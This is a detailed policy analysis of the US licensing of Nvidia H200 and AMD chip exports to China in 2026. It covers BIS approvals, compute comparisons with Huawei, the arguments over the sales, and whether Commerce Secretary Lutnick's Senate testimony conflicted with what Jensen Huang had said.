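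Coons's argument applies to nearly every company in China, so BIS can't use it to tell a safe buyer from a dangerous one. It supports ending the sales and is little help in vetting them. The January rule, by contrast, assumes that officials can separate acceptable customers from unacceptable ones and hold them to conditions. People who accept Coons's argument will not be much reassured if BIS shows that it checked each buyer carefully.

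The definition of a military link also affects which approvals count as errors. If it requires a listing or a supply contract, the approvals for New Matrix and Maginfra look like screening failures that BIS could correct. If exposure to state pressure is enough, the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba are the bigger problem, because those companies could buy far more chips and have the engineers to use them well.

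### How Nvidia and BIS replied

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". This is reasonable as a point about long-term military planning, since Washington could cut off supplies or support. It is less convincing about individual projects, because a military laboratory could run one on borrowed H200s without making its weapons depend on Nvidia, and would have a motive to while Chinese chips were worse.

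Rizzo also defended the licensing itself, saying the process took more than half a year and ended in "strict conditions and limited volumes". The BIS summary is dated only five months after Trump's announcement, so Rizzo was presumably also counting earlier preparation or later reviews. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that BIS had authorized the limited shipments it made and that they were legal. This addresses an accusation of smuggling by Nvidia, but the critics mostly object that BIS should not have given permission.

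AMD said that it complies with US export laws and maintains "rigorous processes" to do so.

BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures concern its overall enforcement, not its reasons for approving New Matrix. After the committee released the records, a spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies consult on licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on both denials and approvals.

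Three people with knowledge of the matter said in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. Haste could explain how a firm with an empty office passed the review, but not how Tencent did, because its place on the Pentagon's list had been public for more than a year.

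## Would the sales have threatened the US lead in AI?

The H200s that BIS had licensed by May 2026 would have given Chinese companies useful extra compute, but too little to end the US lead. The 579,868 chips equaled about a fifth of the computing power then available to China and about 2 percent of the US stock. Exporters had applied to sell far more, which could have narrowed the gap considerably.

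Leading AI models need enormous amounts of compute, which Chinese developers lack. The H200 is better than Huawei's chips, and Chinese factories cannot make enough weaker chips to compensate. Opponents therefore argue that large H200 sales would relieve the shortage and help Chinese developers catch up. The evidence of a shortage is strong, so most of the disagreement is about how many chips China would get and what it would do without them.

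### Are Chinese developers short of compute?

McGuire argues that compute is the one ingredient of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He calculates that the compute needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a developer with a fixed number of chips quickly falls behind. OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and experts cited in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expect that training a leading model could take millions of chips by 2030.

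Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at the American AI company Anthropic, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee a week before Trump allowed the sales. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025, *Statement for the Record*).

DeepSeek's experience supports this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its AI work for users on Western hardware.

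Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind American ones, and that Chinese developers were short of money as well as computing power. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot buy enough chips. If he is right, H200 sales would also increase their investment.

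Chinese developers have also found ways to cope with limited compute. Chan lists more efficient model designs, smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is accurate, Chinese companies can build large models without Nvidia chips, though more slowly and at greater expense.

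### How does the H200 compare with Chinese chips?

Analysts often measure compute in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an earlier Hopper chip with the same calculating speed as the H200 but less memory, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The unit ignores differences in memory and software.

The table compares the H200 with chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Most of the Huawei figures come from a September 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The 910C's speed comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

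| Chip | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |

Huawei's 2026 chips, the two 950 models, are slower than its 910C from 2025. Epoch AI says this is because TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, while Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. Large processors are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller to get more working chips.

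The gap is probably wider in practice. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 76 percent on paper. Software is one likely reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

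McGuire expected Huawei to overtake the H200 with the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. Huawei may now do so sooner, because it presented a faster schedule in September 2026 (Somala and Bye, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese company, has already reported that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on some measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). These are the manufacturer's own results on selected tests, so they are weak evidence of an overall lead.

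### Can China make enough chips of its own?

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Huawei will not make up for its weaker chips by building more of them in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's range most favorable to Huawei.

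Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Chan cites figures showing that Huawei accounted for about half of the Chinese-made AI chips sold in China in 2025. Doubling Huawei's output to allow for its competitors would still leave China's total below 8 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

Memory is the main obstacle to Huawei's production of AI chips. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Many of the rest depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up during the year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

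In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

#### The Horinger data center

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how the shortage affects a single site. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the buildings, then estimated how much electricity the computers could use from how much heat the equipment could remove. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

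Cottier and Bye concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs were operating at Horinger, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The estimate is uncertain because nobody counted the chips. The researchers' 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

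A company that bought all 75,000 chips allowed under its H200 license would get almost as much compute as Huawei has at one of the largest AI data centers in China.

### What could Chinese companies do with the licensed chips?

The time needed to train a model depends on the number of calculations, the number of chips and how fast they work:

Training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of speed used)

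An H200 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data. If a developer gets 40 percent of the maximum speed, 75,000 H200s would together perform about 3 × 10^19 operations a second.

If the training run needs 10^26 operations, the level above which a 2025 California law classes a model as "frontier", the 75,000 chips would finish it in about 39 days. All 579,868 licensed H200s would take about 5 days.

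The 5-day figure counts all the chips together, but the licenses went to separate firms, many of them competitors, with no plan to pool their chips. Baidu's 43,000 chips alone would take about 68 days if they were all H200s, and BYD's 4,000 would take about two years. The firms would also need some of the chips to serve their users.

A 39-day training run is practical, so one full allowance of chips would be enough to train a very large model. But if leading developers' computing needs keep growing at the rate McGuire calculates, an equivalent run a year later would take the same chips about 164 days.

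#### Compared with what each country already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power in spring 2026 (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). They rented or remotely used about 1 million of these in data centers outside China. Chinese-made chips supplied about 900,000, and legal imports and smuggled chips supplied about 450,000 each. The figures for smuggling and remote use are the least certain, but a separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power required for Chinese AI models, gave nearly the same total.

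*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that computing capacity equivalent to 12 million H100s is about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Applying the US share to the world total gives a rough US figure of 32 million H100 equivalents.

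| Compute | H100-equivalents | Licensed H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's estimated output in 2026 | 880,000 | 66% |
| Colossus 2, autumn 2026 | about 1.1 million | about 50% |
| Used by OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 34% |
| Available to China, spring 2026 | 2.8 million | 21% |
| Nvidia's estimated output in 2026 | 23 million | 2.5% |
| US stock, mid-2026 | about 32 million | about 2% |

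One American company, OpenAI, was already using about three times as much compute as all the licensed H200s could provide, based on the OpenAI figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

The 300,000 licensed AMD chips would add at most about 400,000 H100-equivalents to the total, because the January rule's performance limit caps each chip at about 1.3. Together, the Nvidia and AMD licenses could have given China about as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. That would matter a great deal to Chinese companies, though the United States would still have many times more compute.

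McGuire's warning assumed that China would buy 3 million H200s in 2026. He calculated that this would give China more compute than it could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028 or 2029. By ChinaTalk's estimate, it would have more than doubled China's compute. BIS had licensed less than a fifth of the 3 million by May, but McGuire's assumption was still reasonable because exporters had asked to sell about 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips.

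The sales might also have replaced some compute that Chinese companies would have obtained anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If those chips are about as efficient as OpenAI's, they provide around 1.3 million H100-equivalents of compute, more than twice as much as the licensed H200s. A company that bought licensed chips instead of smuggled ones would gain a legal supply and technical support, but China's total compute would rise by less than the licensed amount.

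Any advantage from a single batch would also fade. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. To keep narrowing the gap, China would need more licenses every year and eventually permission to buy newer chips.

### The case for selling

Huang set out Nvidia's general position in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He argues that America benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country.

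Both company witnesses have a financial interest in the outcome. Huang's company, Nvidia, would profit from the sales. At the December hearing, Senator Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, competes with Chinese AI developers and buys large amounts of compute, so it would benefit if those rivals had fewer chips and American customers had more. Either witness may still be right, but their interests are a reason to give more weight to independent estimates of what China can make.

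#### Keeping China dependent on American technology

Developers write software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's CUDA tools, and moving that software to another chip takes time and money. Lutnick said in July 2025, when the debate was about the H20, that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Benzinga, some analysts also think controlled sales would preserve US leverage because Washington could threaten to cut off supplies.

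Chan's testimony gives this argument some independent support. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the growth of China's chip industry in the longer term, because they push Chinese developers to work with Huawei and other local suppliers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. Chan still supported continuing to restrict cutting-edge chips.

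Critics reply that Beijing would not let China become dependent on American chips. Chhabra says the government wants China to be able to do without foreign technology, and would use the chips as "breathing room" until China's own were good enough. FDD describes the purchases as a temporary measure that Beijing can reverse.

In 2026 Beijing discouraged companies from buying H200s even after Washington allowed the sales, which mostly supports the critics. A government worried mainly about its AI companies' immediate needs would have let them buy the chips. Beijing's behavior also counts against McGuire's December 2025 claim that China was almost certainly refusing chips such as the H20 as a tactic to get better ones, since the H200 is a better chip.

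Lutnick's position had also changed. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said China should "stop using our tools to compete with us". Warren, Schumer and five other senators quoted the remark back to him in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

#### Slowing Huawei

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, argued in 2025 that selling China less advanced Nvidia chips would deny Huawei a huge home market. With the income and experience from that market, he said, Huawei could improve its products and compete with American companies abroad.

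Concern about Huawei also influenced the H200 decision. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials had focused on the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Huawei chips. They found it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. They also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, challenged this reasoning in a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He pointed out that the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips, which matters when a country has few of them. He also cited evidence that the 910C's main parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, and doubted that China could mass-produce the chip on its own.

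Later evidence supports Moolenaar. Epoch AI's September estimate for 2026 was 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, far below the figure officials had considered. Epoch AI does think Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large linked systems, but Huawei would need many more chips to build them in large numbers.

The shortage also weakens Sacks's argument in the near term. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H200 sales take few customers away from it and might even free some Huawei chips for sale abroad. The argument could strengthen around 2028, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown substantially. By then, Huawei might have enough chips for customers' preference for Nvidia to limit its sales.

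#### Paying for American research

Defenders say income from China helps Nvidia pay for research on its next chips. That income could be large, since McGuire estimates that China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

But McGuire also says that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. Sales to China would add much to Nvidia's research budget only if the company has H200s, or the capacity to make them, that other customers do not want. Such a surplus may be more likely with an older chip, but it conflicts with the idea that China urgently needs to be kept from buying chips Americans also want.

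If the January rule's condition on US orders works, it answers much of the worry about supply.

#### Keeping the newest chips at home

Even with the sales, Chinese firms would not be able to buy Blackwell or Rubin chips, so American companies would keep a large advantage in chip quality. This fits Huang's view that Americans should have the best chips first.

McGuire counters that comparing the H200 with new American chips leaves out what China could otherwise obtain. The H200 is older, but Huawei did not expect to match it for about two years after Trump's decision. The H200 also has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, the Blackwell chip that Trump had declined to let Nvidia sell to China. Chhabra likewise urged the government to refuse exports of "H200-class chips".

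Both comparisons are accurate. Keeping newer chips at home preserves an American lead, but the size of that lead depends on how many older chips China can buy.

#### Getting something in return

Lutnick also defended chip sales as part of a trade bargain. According to SemiAnalysis, he argued that China would not resume shipping materials that American supply chains need until Nvidia resumed sales. This argument can hold even if the sales reduce the US lead in AI, as long as the materials are worth more to the United States than the advantage it gives up.

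Chhabra objects that China could keep asking for advanced technology while releasing basic materials a little at a time. In his view, it could then stop buying the technology once it could make its own. The strength of the bargain depends on whether China's commitments last as long as the chips, which a company can use for years after a trade agreement breaks down.

### Is the threat military or commercial?

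Schumer's May post was mainly about economic competition. In the full sentence, quoted by Benzinga, he said the AI race "will shape the global economy for decades". In their December letter to Lutnick, senators raised both economic and military concerns. They asked whether H200s could help develop biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, and worried that American startups, universities and national laboratories would lose access to chips.

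Chinese companies would pose a commercial threat if they built better or cheaper AI products and won customers from American companies. Their ability to do so depends heavily on scale, because companies need compute to train models and serve millions of users. The United States was well ahead in scale. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

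China could still compete commercially without the largest models. Chan says its companies are concentrating on efficient models, robots and factory uses, and on models that anyone can download and adapt. H200s would help them compete this way too, because the chips' fast memory is useful for running trained models. McGuire says a large supply could also let Chinese companies build data centers abroad to compete with American cloud providers.

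A military threat depends less on each country's total computing power. A laboratory might need only a few thousand chips to adapt an existing model for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis, and a 7-to-1 American advantage in compute would not prevent that. But a project that small could probably use smuggled or Chinese-made chips, so blocking licensed sales might not stop it either.

Licensed H200s would help China's military most if a Chinese company used them to train a much more capable general model and the armed forces then adopted it. The same model would then pose both a commercial and a military threat, and the number of chips would matter to both.

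## Did Lutnick's testimony conflict with what Huang had said?

Lutnick's testimony conflicted with what Huang had reportedly said on one point, whether Beijing had allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200. Lutnick told senators on April 22, 2026, that it had not. CNBC had reported on March 17 that Huang said Nvidia had clearance from both the U.S. and Chinese governments. The most likely explanation is that Beijing had let companies place orders but not complete the purchases. Neither man said that any chips had reached China.

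Coons wrote to Lutnick about the mismatch. He was also still waiting for an answer to a question from the hearing about how many H200s the Commerce Department had licensed.

### What Lutnick told the senators

The hearing was a session of the subcommittee that funds Lutnick's department, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and he was the only witness. It lasted more than an hour and a half and dealt mostly with subjects such as rural broadband and fisheries. The H200 came up in two exchanges totaling about four minutes, according to the transcript in Rev's *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*.

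Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, who raised the issue first, reminded Lutnick that at his confirmation hearing he had said China should stop using American tools to compete with the United States. She then asked him to assure her that the administration would stop chip sales that would help modernize China's military. She said Admiral Paparo had told the Armed Services Committee the day before that he was concerned about China's access to advanced chips.

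Lutnick did not give that assurance. He described a "delicate balance" in relations with China, which he said Trump understood best. He said "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance", and that the chips in question were years older than Blackwell. He finished by saying of sales, "I would tell you they have not bought any as of today."

Shaheen, who was out of time, urged Lutnick to look at the intelligence, which she said did not support his account of "what we are selling to China". The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) took her to mean that the United States was exporting top-quality chips. She may instead have meant that the H200 was more useful to China than Lutnick had suggested.

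Coons turned to the subject about 25 minutes later, with a minute and a half left. He also cited Paparo, who had testified that giving China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) more advanced AI would harm American service members. Coons then asked how many H200s the department had licensed, how many more it intended to license, and why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the PLA.

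Lutnick said that the H200 was "not in the top category". Coons interrupted to say that the chips were still "incredibly powerful" and that China could not otherwise get them. Lutnick then said that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but that the central government "has not let them as of yet buy the chips" because it wanted to keep their investment focused on China's own industry. As a result, he said, "we have not sold them chips as of yet."

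Coons asked Lutnick to confirm that no H200s had gone to companies affiliated with the People's Republic of China. Lutnick replied, "That's my understanding as I sit here with you today." Coons called this encouraging and said he hoped the administration would "not license any H200 sales".

Lutnick did not answer any of Coons's three questions. He explained why there were no sales, and Coons used his last seconds to confirm that instead of asking again for a number. The department must have had a number, because Nvidia had disclosed a US license two months earlier. On February 10, Lutnick had also told the same subcommittee that the terms were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them, as BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported.

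Lutnick hedged his statement about Beijing, and he may have been relying on secondhand information. Later in the hearing, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked him about another export rule that the administration had suspended for China. Lutnick replied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the trade team for China "and I focus on the rest of the world", though he added that he was part of the team.

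### What Huang said in March

Huang spoke to reporters on March 17 at GTC, Nvidia's developers' conference in San Jose. Briefly's *Nvidia H200 back on in China, production ramping* quotes him as saying, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200." He said Nvidia had purchase orders from many customers and was restarting production. The situation had been different two or three weeks earlier, he said, "but that's our condition today".

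Huang did not say in that passage who had licensed the sales. Tom's Hardware, which had a reporter in the room, took him to mean US export licenses (*Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*), as did Caixin Global (*Nvidia gets license to sell advanced H200 chips to China*, 2026). That reading fits the timing, since Nvidia had reported in late February that it had a US license for only "small amounts" of H200s, and licenses for "many customers" would have been a change over the weeks he mentioned.

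The claim about Beijing came from two other reports, by Reuters and CNBC. Reuters reported that day, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Beijing had now also issued licenses for many customers. The Reuters story, which The Standard in Hong Kong published as *Nvidia gets Beijing's nod for H200 chip sales*, also cited CNBC's report that Huang had told the channel Nvidia had clearance from both the United States and China.

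The apparent contradiction therefore depends on CNBC's paraphrase. It may well be accurate, but it leaves out whether Huang thought Beijing's clearance was final and whether it covered every customer. Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026), also published on March 17, still described China's acceptance of the chips as an open question.

In the Reuters story, a source at a Chinese company did not know whether the government had given final approval, but said Nvidia had told the company it could now place purchase orders. If other customers ordered on the same advice, their orders do not independently confirm that Beijing had agreed. China's embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics".

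Huang called another part of the story, which said that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chip for China, "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026). His denial does not settle whether the story was right about the H200.

#### Orders and production

The purchase orders were a real change. In January, Huang was still waiting to see them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China are about to* (2026).

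The restart of production is weaker evidence that Beijing had agreed, because Nvidia had built H200s for China before without permission to sell them. On January 6, a week before the US rule, Huang said "H200s are flowing through the line", according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Caixin Global's *Nvidia resumes H200 chip production for Chinese market on strong demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia was still working out the details of its export licenses with the US government at the time. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the same day that the company did not know when Washington would approve its applications.

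Nvidia later halted production for China, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor cited. The restart in March showed that Nvidia expected sales, but it had also expected them in January.

### What Coons asked in his letter

*Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026), a May 5 press release from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, includes the full text of Coons's letter. He probably wrote the letter on April 30, because it asks for shipments "as of today" and the release replaces "today" with that date. He asked for a reply within a week, so the deadline was May 7, or May 12 if the week began when he published the letter.

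He wrote that Lutnick's statements "appear to contradict Huang's comments" and asked him to clarify the facts. He made three requests:

- the number of H200s that the department had licensed for export to China
- how many more it planned to license
- how many H200s had already gone to China, if any.

The first two were repeats of questions from the hearing. The third replaced his question about how Lutnick could be confident that Alibaba's chips would not reach the army.

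Coons wrote that letting "any companies in China" buy the chips was a serious risk to national security and economic leadership because of the control that the Chinese Communist Party and the PLA have over private companies. At the hearing, he had said more bluntly that anything sold to a commercial firm in China "is accessible to the military". That may be why the letter asks for quantities but not names.

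The letter also describes the hearing inaccurately in two places. In one, Coons wrote that Lutnick had noted that his department "has licensed the export" of the chips. Lutnick implied this when he blamed Beijing for the lack of sales, but he never said it. His silence on licenses was a better reason to follow up than the letter suggests.

Coons also wrote that he had asked whether any H200s had been "exported". At the hearing he asked whether any had been "sold", which is a different question, and Lutnick answered about sales.

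### Where the two accounts differ

The table compares the two accounts on the four events that a lawful delivery requires.

| Event | Huang, March 17 | Lutnick, April 22 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US license | Nvidia had licenses for "many customers" | Gave no number and did not say whether licenses existed | No |
| Chinese permission | Nvidia had clearance from both governments, according to CNBC | Beijing had not yet let companies buy | Yes, if CNBC's paraphrase is right and nothing changed in between |
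| Order | Nvidia had purchase orders from many customers | Chinese companies "have not bought any" | Only if placing an order counts as buying |
| Shipment | Nvidia was restarting production | No chips sold | No |

Almost everything Huang said could be true even if, as Lutnick stated, there had been no sales. A company that has just received orders and is restarting its production line would normally have few deliveries to report.

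The difference over orders is probably one of wording. Nvidia could count a purchase order as secured business, while a Commerce official might count a sale only once the chips had been delivered. David Peters had used similar language in his February testimony, saying "so far none have been sold", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia says restarting production of China-bound chips* (2026). Even so, a senator who heard that Chinese companies had "not bought any" chips could easily conclude that they had not ordered any.

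The two men's statements are harder to reconcile on whether China had given permission. Lutnick said there were no sales because Beijing had refused, but Huang had reportedly said that Beijing had agreed.

### Had Beijing given permission?

Reports from January to May suggest that Beijing approved purchases in some form more than once but did not let companies complete them.

#### The January approvals

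In late January, Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter as saying that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s in total by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. One of them said the approvals came during a visit by Huang to China. Other companies were still waiting for approval. Taken alone, the report seems to contradict Lutnick, who said three months later that Beijing had not let cloud companies buy the chips.

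But the same report, which The Standard carried, said the approvals came with conditions that officials were still deciding. A fifth source said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning their approvals into purchase orders. Officials had discussed requiring companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase. Reuters later described the January approvals as "preliminary" and reported that the AI developer DeepSeek had also received one.

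Chinese customs authorities had also told agents earlier in January that H200s could not enter the country. A company with permission to buy the chips could therefore still be unable to import them.

The 400,000 figure was also more than Washington would later allow the three companies. The licenses that became public in November allowed Alibaba to buy 75,000 chips and Tencent 150,000. If ByteDance had the usual maximum of 75,000, the three could buy at most 300,000, however many Beijing had approved.

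Reuters reported in December that Chinese companies had placed orders for more than two million H200s, but in January Huang was still waiting for purchase orders. The December figure is better read as a measure of demand than as a count of firm orders.

#### Nvidia's own statements in February

Nvidia did not treat the January approvals as final, though it had commercial reasons to do so. In a securities filing in late February, it said the US government had granted a license that month for "small amounts of H200 products to specific China-based customers". It also said it did not know whether China would allow any imports, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia left data-center revenue from China out of its sales forecast for the quarter.

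A month after Beijing had reportedly approved 400,000 chips, Nvidia could not say whether any would be allowed into China. This is the best evidence of how much the January approvals meant in practice, because Nvidia has to be careful about what it tells investors.

#### From March to May

Beijing may have gone further in the three weeks between that filing and Huang's remarks. The Reuters source said it had, and CNBC reported the same. But both accounts could come from Nvidia, and the Chinese company Reuters spoke to could not confirm them.

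By mid-May, Chinese companies had US licenses and had placed orders, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Nvidia had not shipped any chips. Reuters' sources said that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. This suggests that Beijing had previously allowed at least some purchases, though if it had given firm permission in March, it would have had to change its mind within two months.

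Beijing might have cleared the purchases by March 17 and blocked them again before Lutnick testified, in which case both men were right when they spoke. The May report does not say when the guidance came, and one source linked the retreat partly to an unexplained change on the US side. But Lutnick said that Beijing had not let companies buy "as of yet", which would be an odd way to describe permission given and then withdrawn.

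Another possibility is that Beijing approved some customers and not others. This explains less, because Alibaba and Tencent, which had the January approvals, are among China's largest cloud companies, the kind of buyer Lutnick said Beijing was holding back.

Conditional permission fits the reports best. Beijing seems to have let companies negotiate and place orders while keeping the power to stop the purchases. China's technology companies needed better chips, but Beijing also wanted them to buy from Chinese suppliers. Huang could then have described this arrangement as clearance, while Lutnick could have called it a refusal. No Chinese approval document is public, so this is an inference from anonymous sources and the companies' actions.

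Each man also had a reason to describe the situation as he did. Huang was speaking in a week when customers and investors were watching Nvidia closely, and an open Chinese market was good news for both. His incentive was limited, though, because he told reporters that his headline forecast that week, more than $1 trillion in revenue by 2027, counted only Blackwell and Rubin systems, not the H200. Lutnick was facing senators who opposed the sales, and hearing that there had been none would reassure them.

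Coons was right to ask for an explanation, but the contradiction is weak evidence that Lutnick misled the subcommittee. Events by mid-May fit Lutnick's account of Beijing better than they fit the clearance that CNBC reported. A stronger criticism is that, by telling Coons that Beijing was blocking the sales, Lutnick avoided saying how many his own department had approved.

### Did Coons get his answers?

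No reply from Lutnick appears to be public. Silence would not have been unusual for him. At the April hearing, Van Hollen complained that Lutnick had not answered two letters, and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Republican chairman, said that he and two colleagues were still waiting for a response to a March 5 letter about broadband.

Lutnick may have answered privately, since BIS said in November that it had kept Congress informed about H200 licenses, though it did not mention Coons. In a letter that month, Coons and Warren asked Lutnick and two other officials to preserve their records on chip exports, including licensing decisions (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

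The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November almost completely answer the first of Coons's three requests. *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by Broadband Breakfast, reports that BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May 11, within days of his deadline. Of those, 579,868 were H200s and the rest were AMD's MI325X. The records do not show how many H200s BIS had licensed by April 22, so it is still unclear what number Lutnick could have given at the hearing. BIS may have approved some of the chips in the 19 days that followed.

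His second request, about future licenses, is still unanswered. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, but that figure doesn't show how many BIS planned to approve.

The licensing total does not satisfy the third request either. Congress got a rough answer on July 14, when BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

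Coons dropped a question from his letter about keeping chips sold to Alibaba away from the army, which could not be answered by counting licenses. At the February 10 hearing, a senator had asked Lutnick a similar question, whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions on the H200, and Lutnick deferred to Trump.

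## Did the licensed chips reach China?

Some of the licensed chips reached China, but probably fewer than a fifth. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the three months to October 25, 2026, enough to pay for roughly 37,000 to 96,000 H200s. BIS had licensed 579,868 by May. Beijing's import limits explain most of the gap between licenses and sales, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

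| Date in 2026 | State of deliveries | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | None | Anonymous sources |
| July 14 | "Very few" | BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, to Congress |
| August 21 | ByteDance and Tencent have some chips | Press reports |
| Quarter to October 25 | $2.4 billion of sales | Nvidia |
| November 6 | About 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong | Two anonymous sources |
| November 17 | Nvidia no longer shipping | Nvidia |

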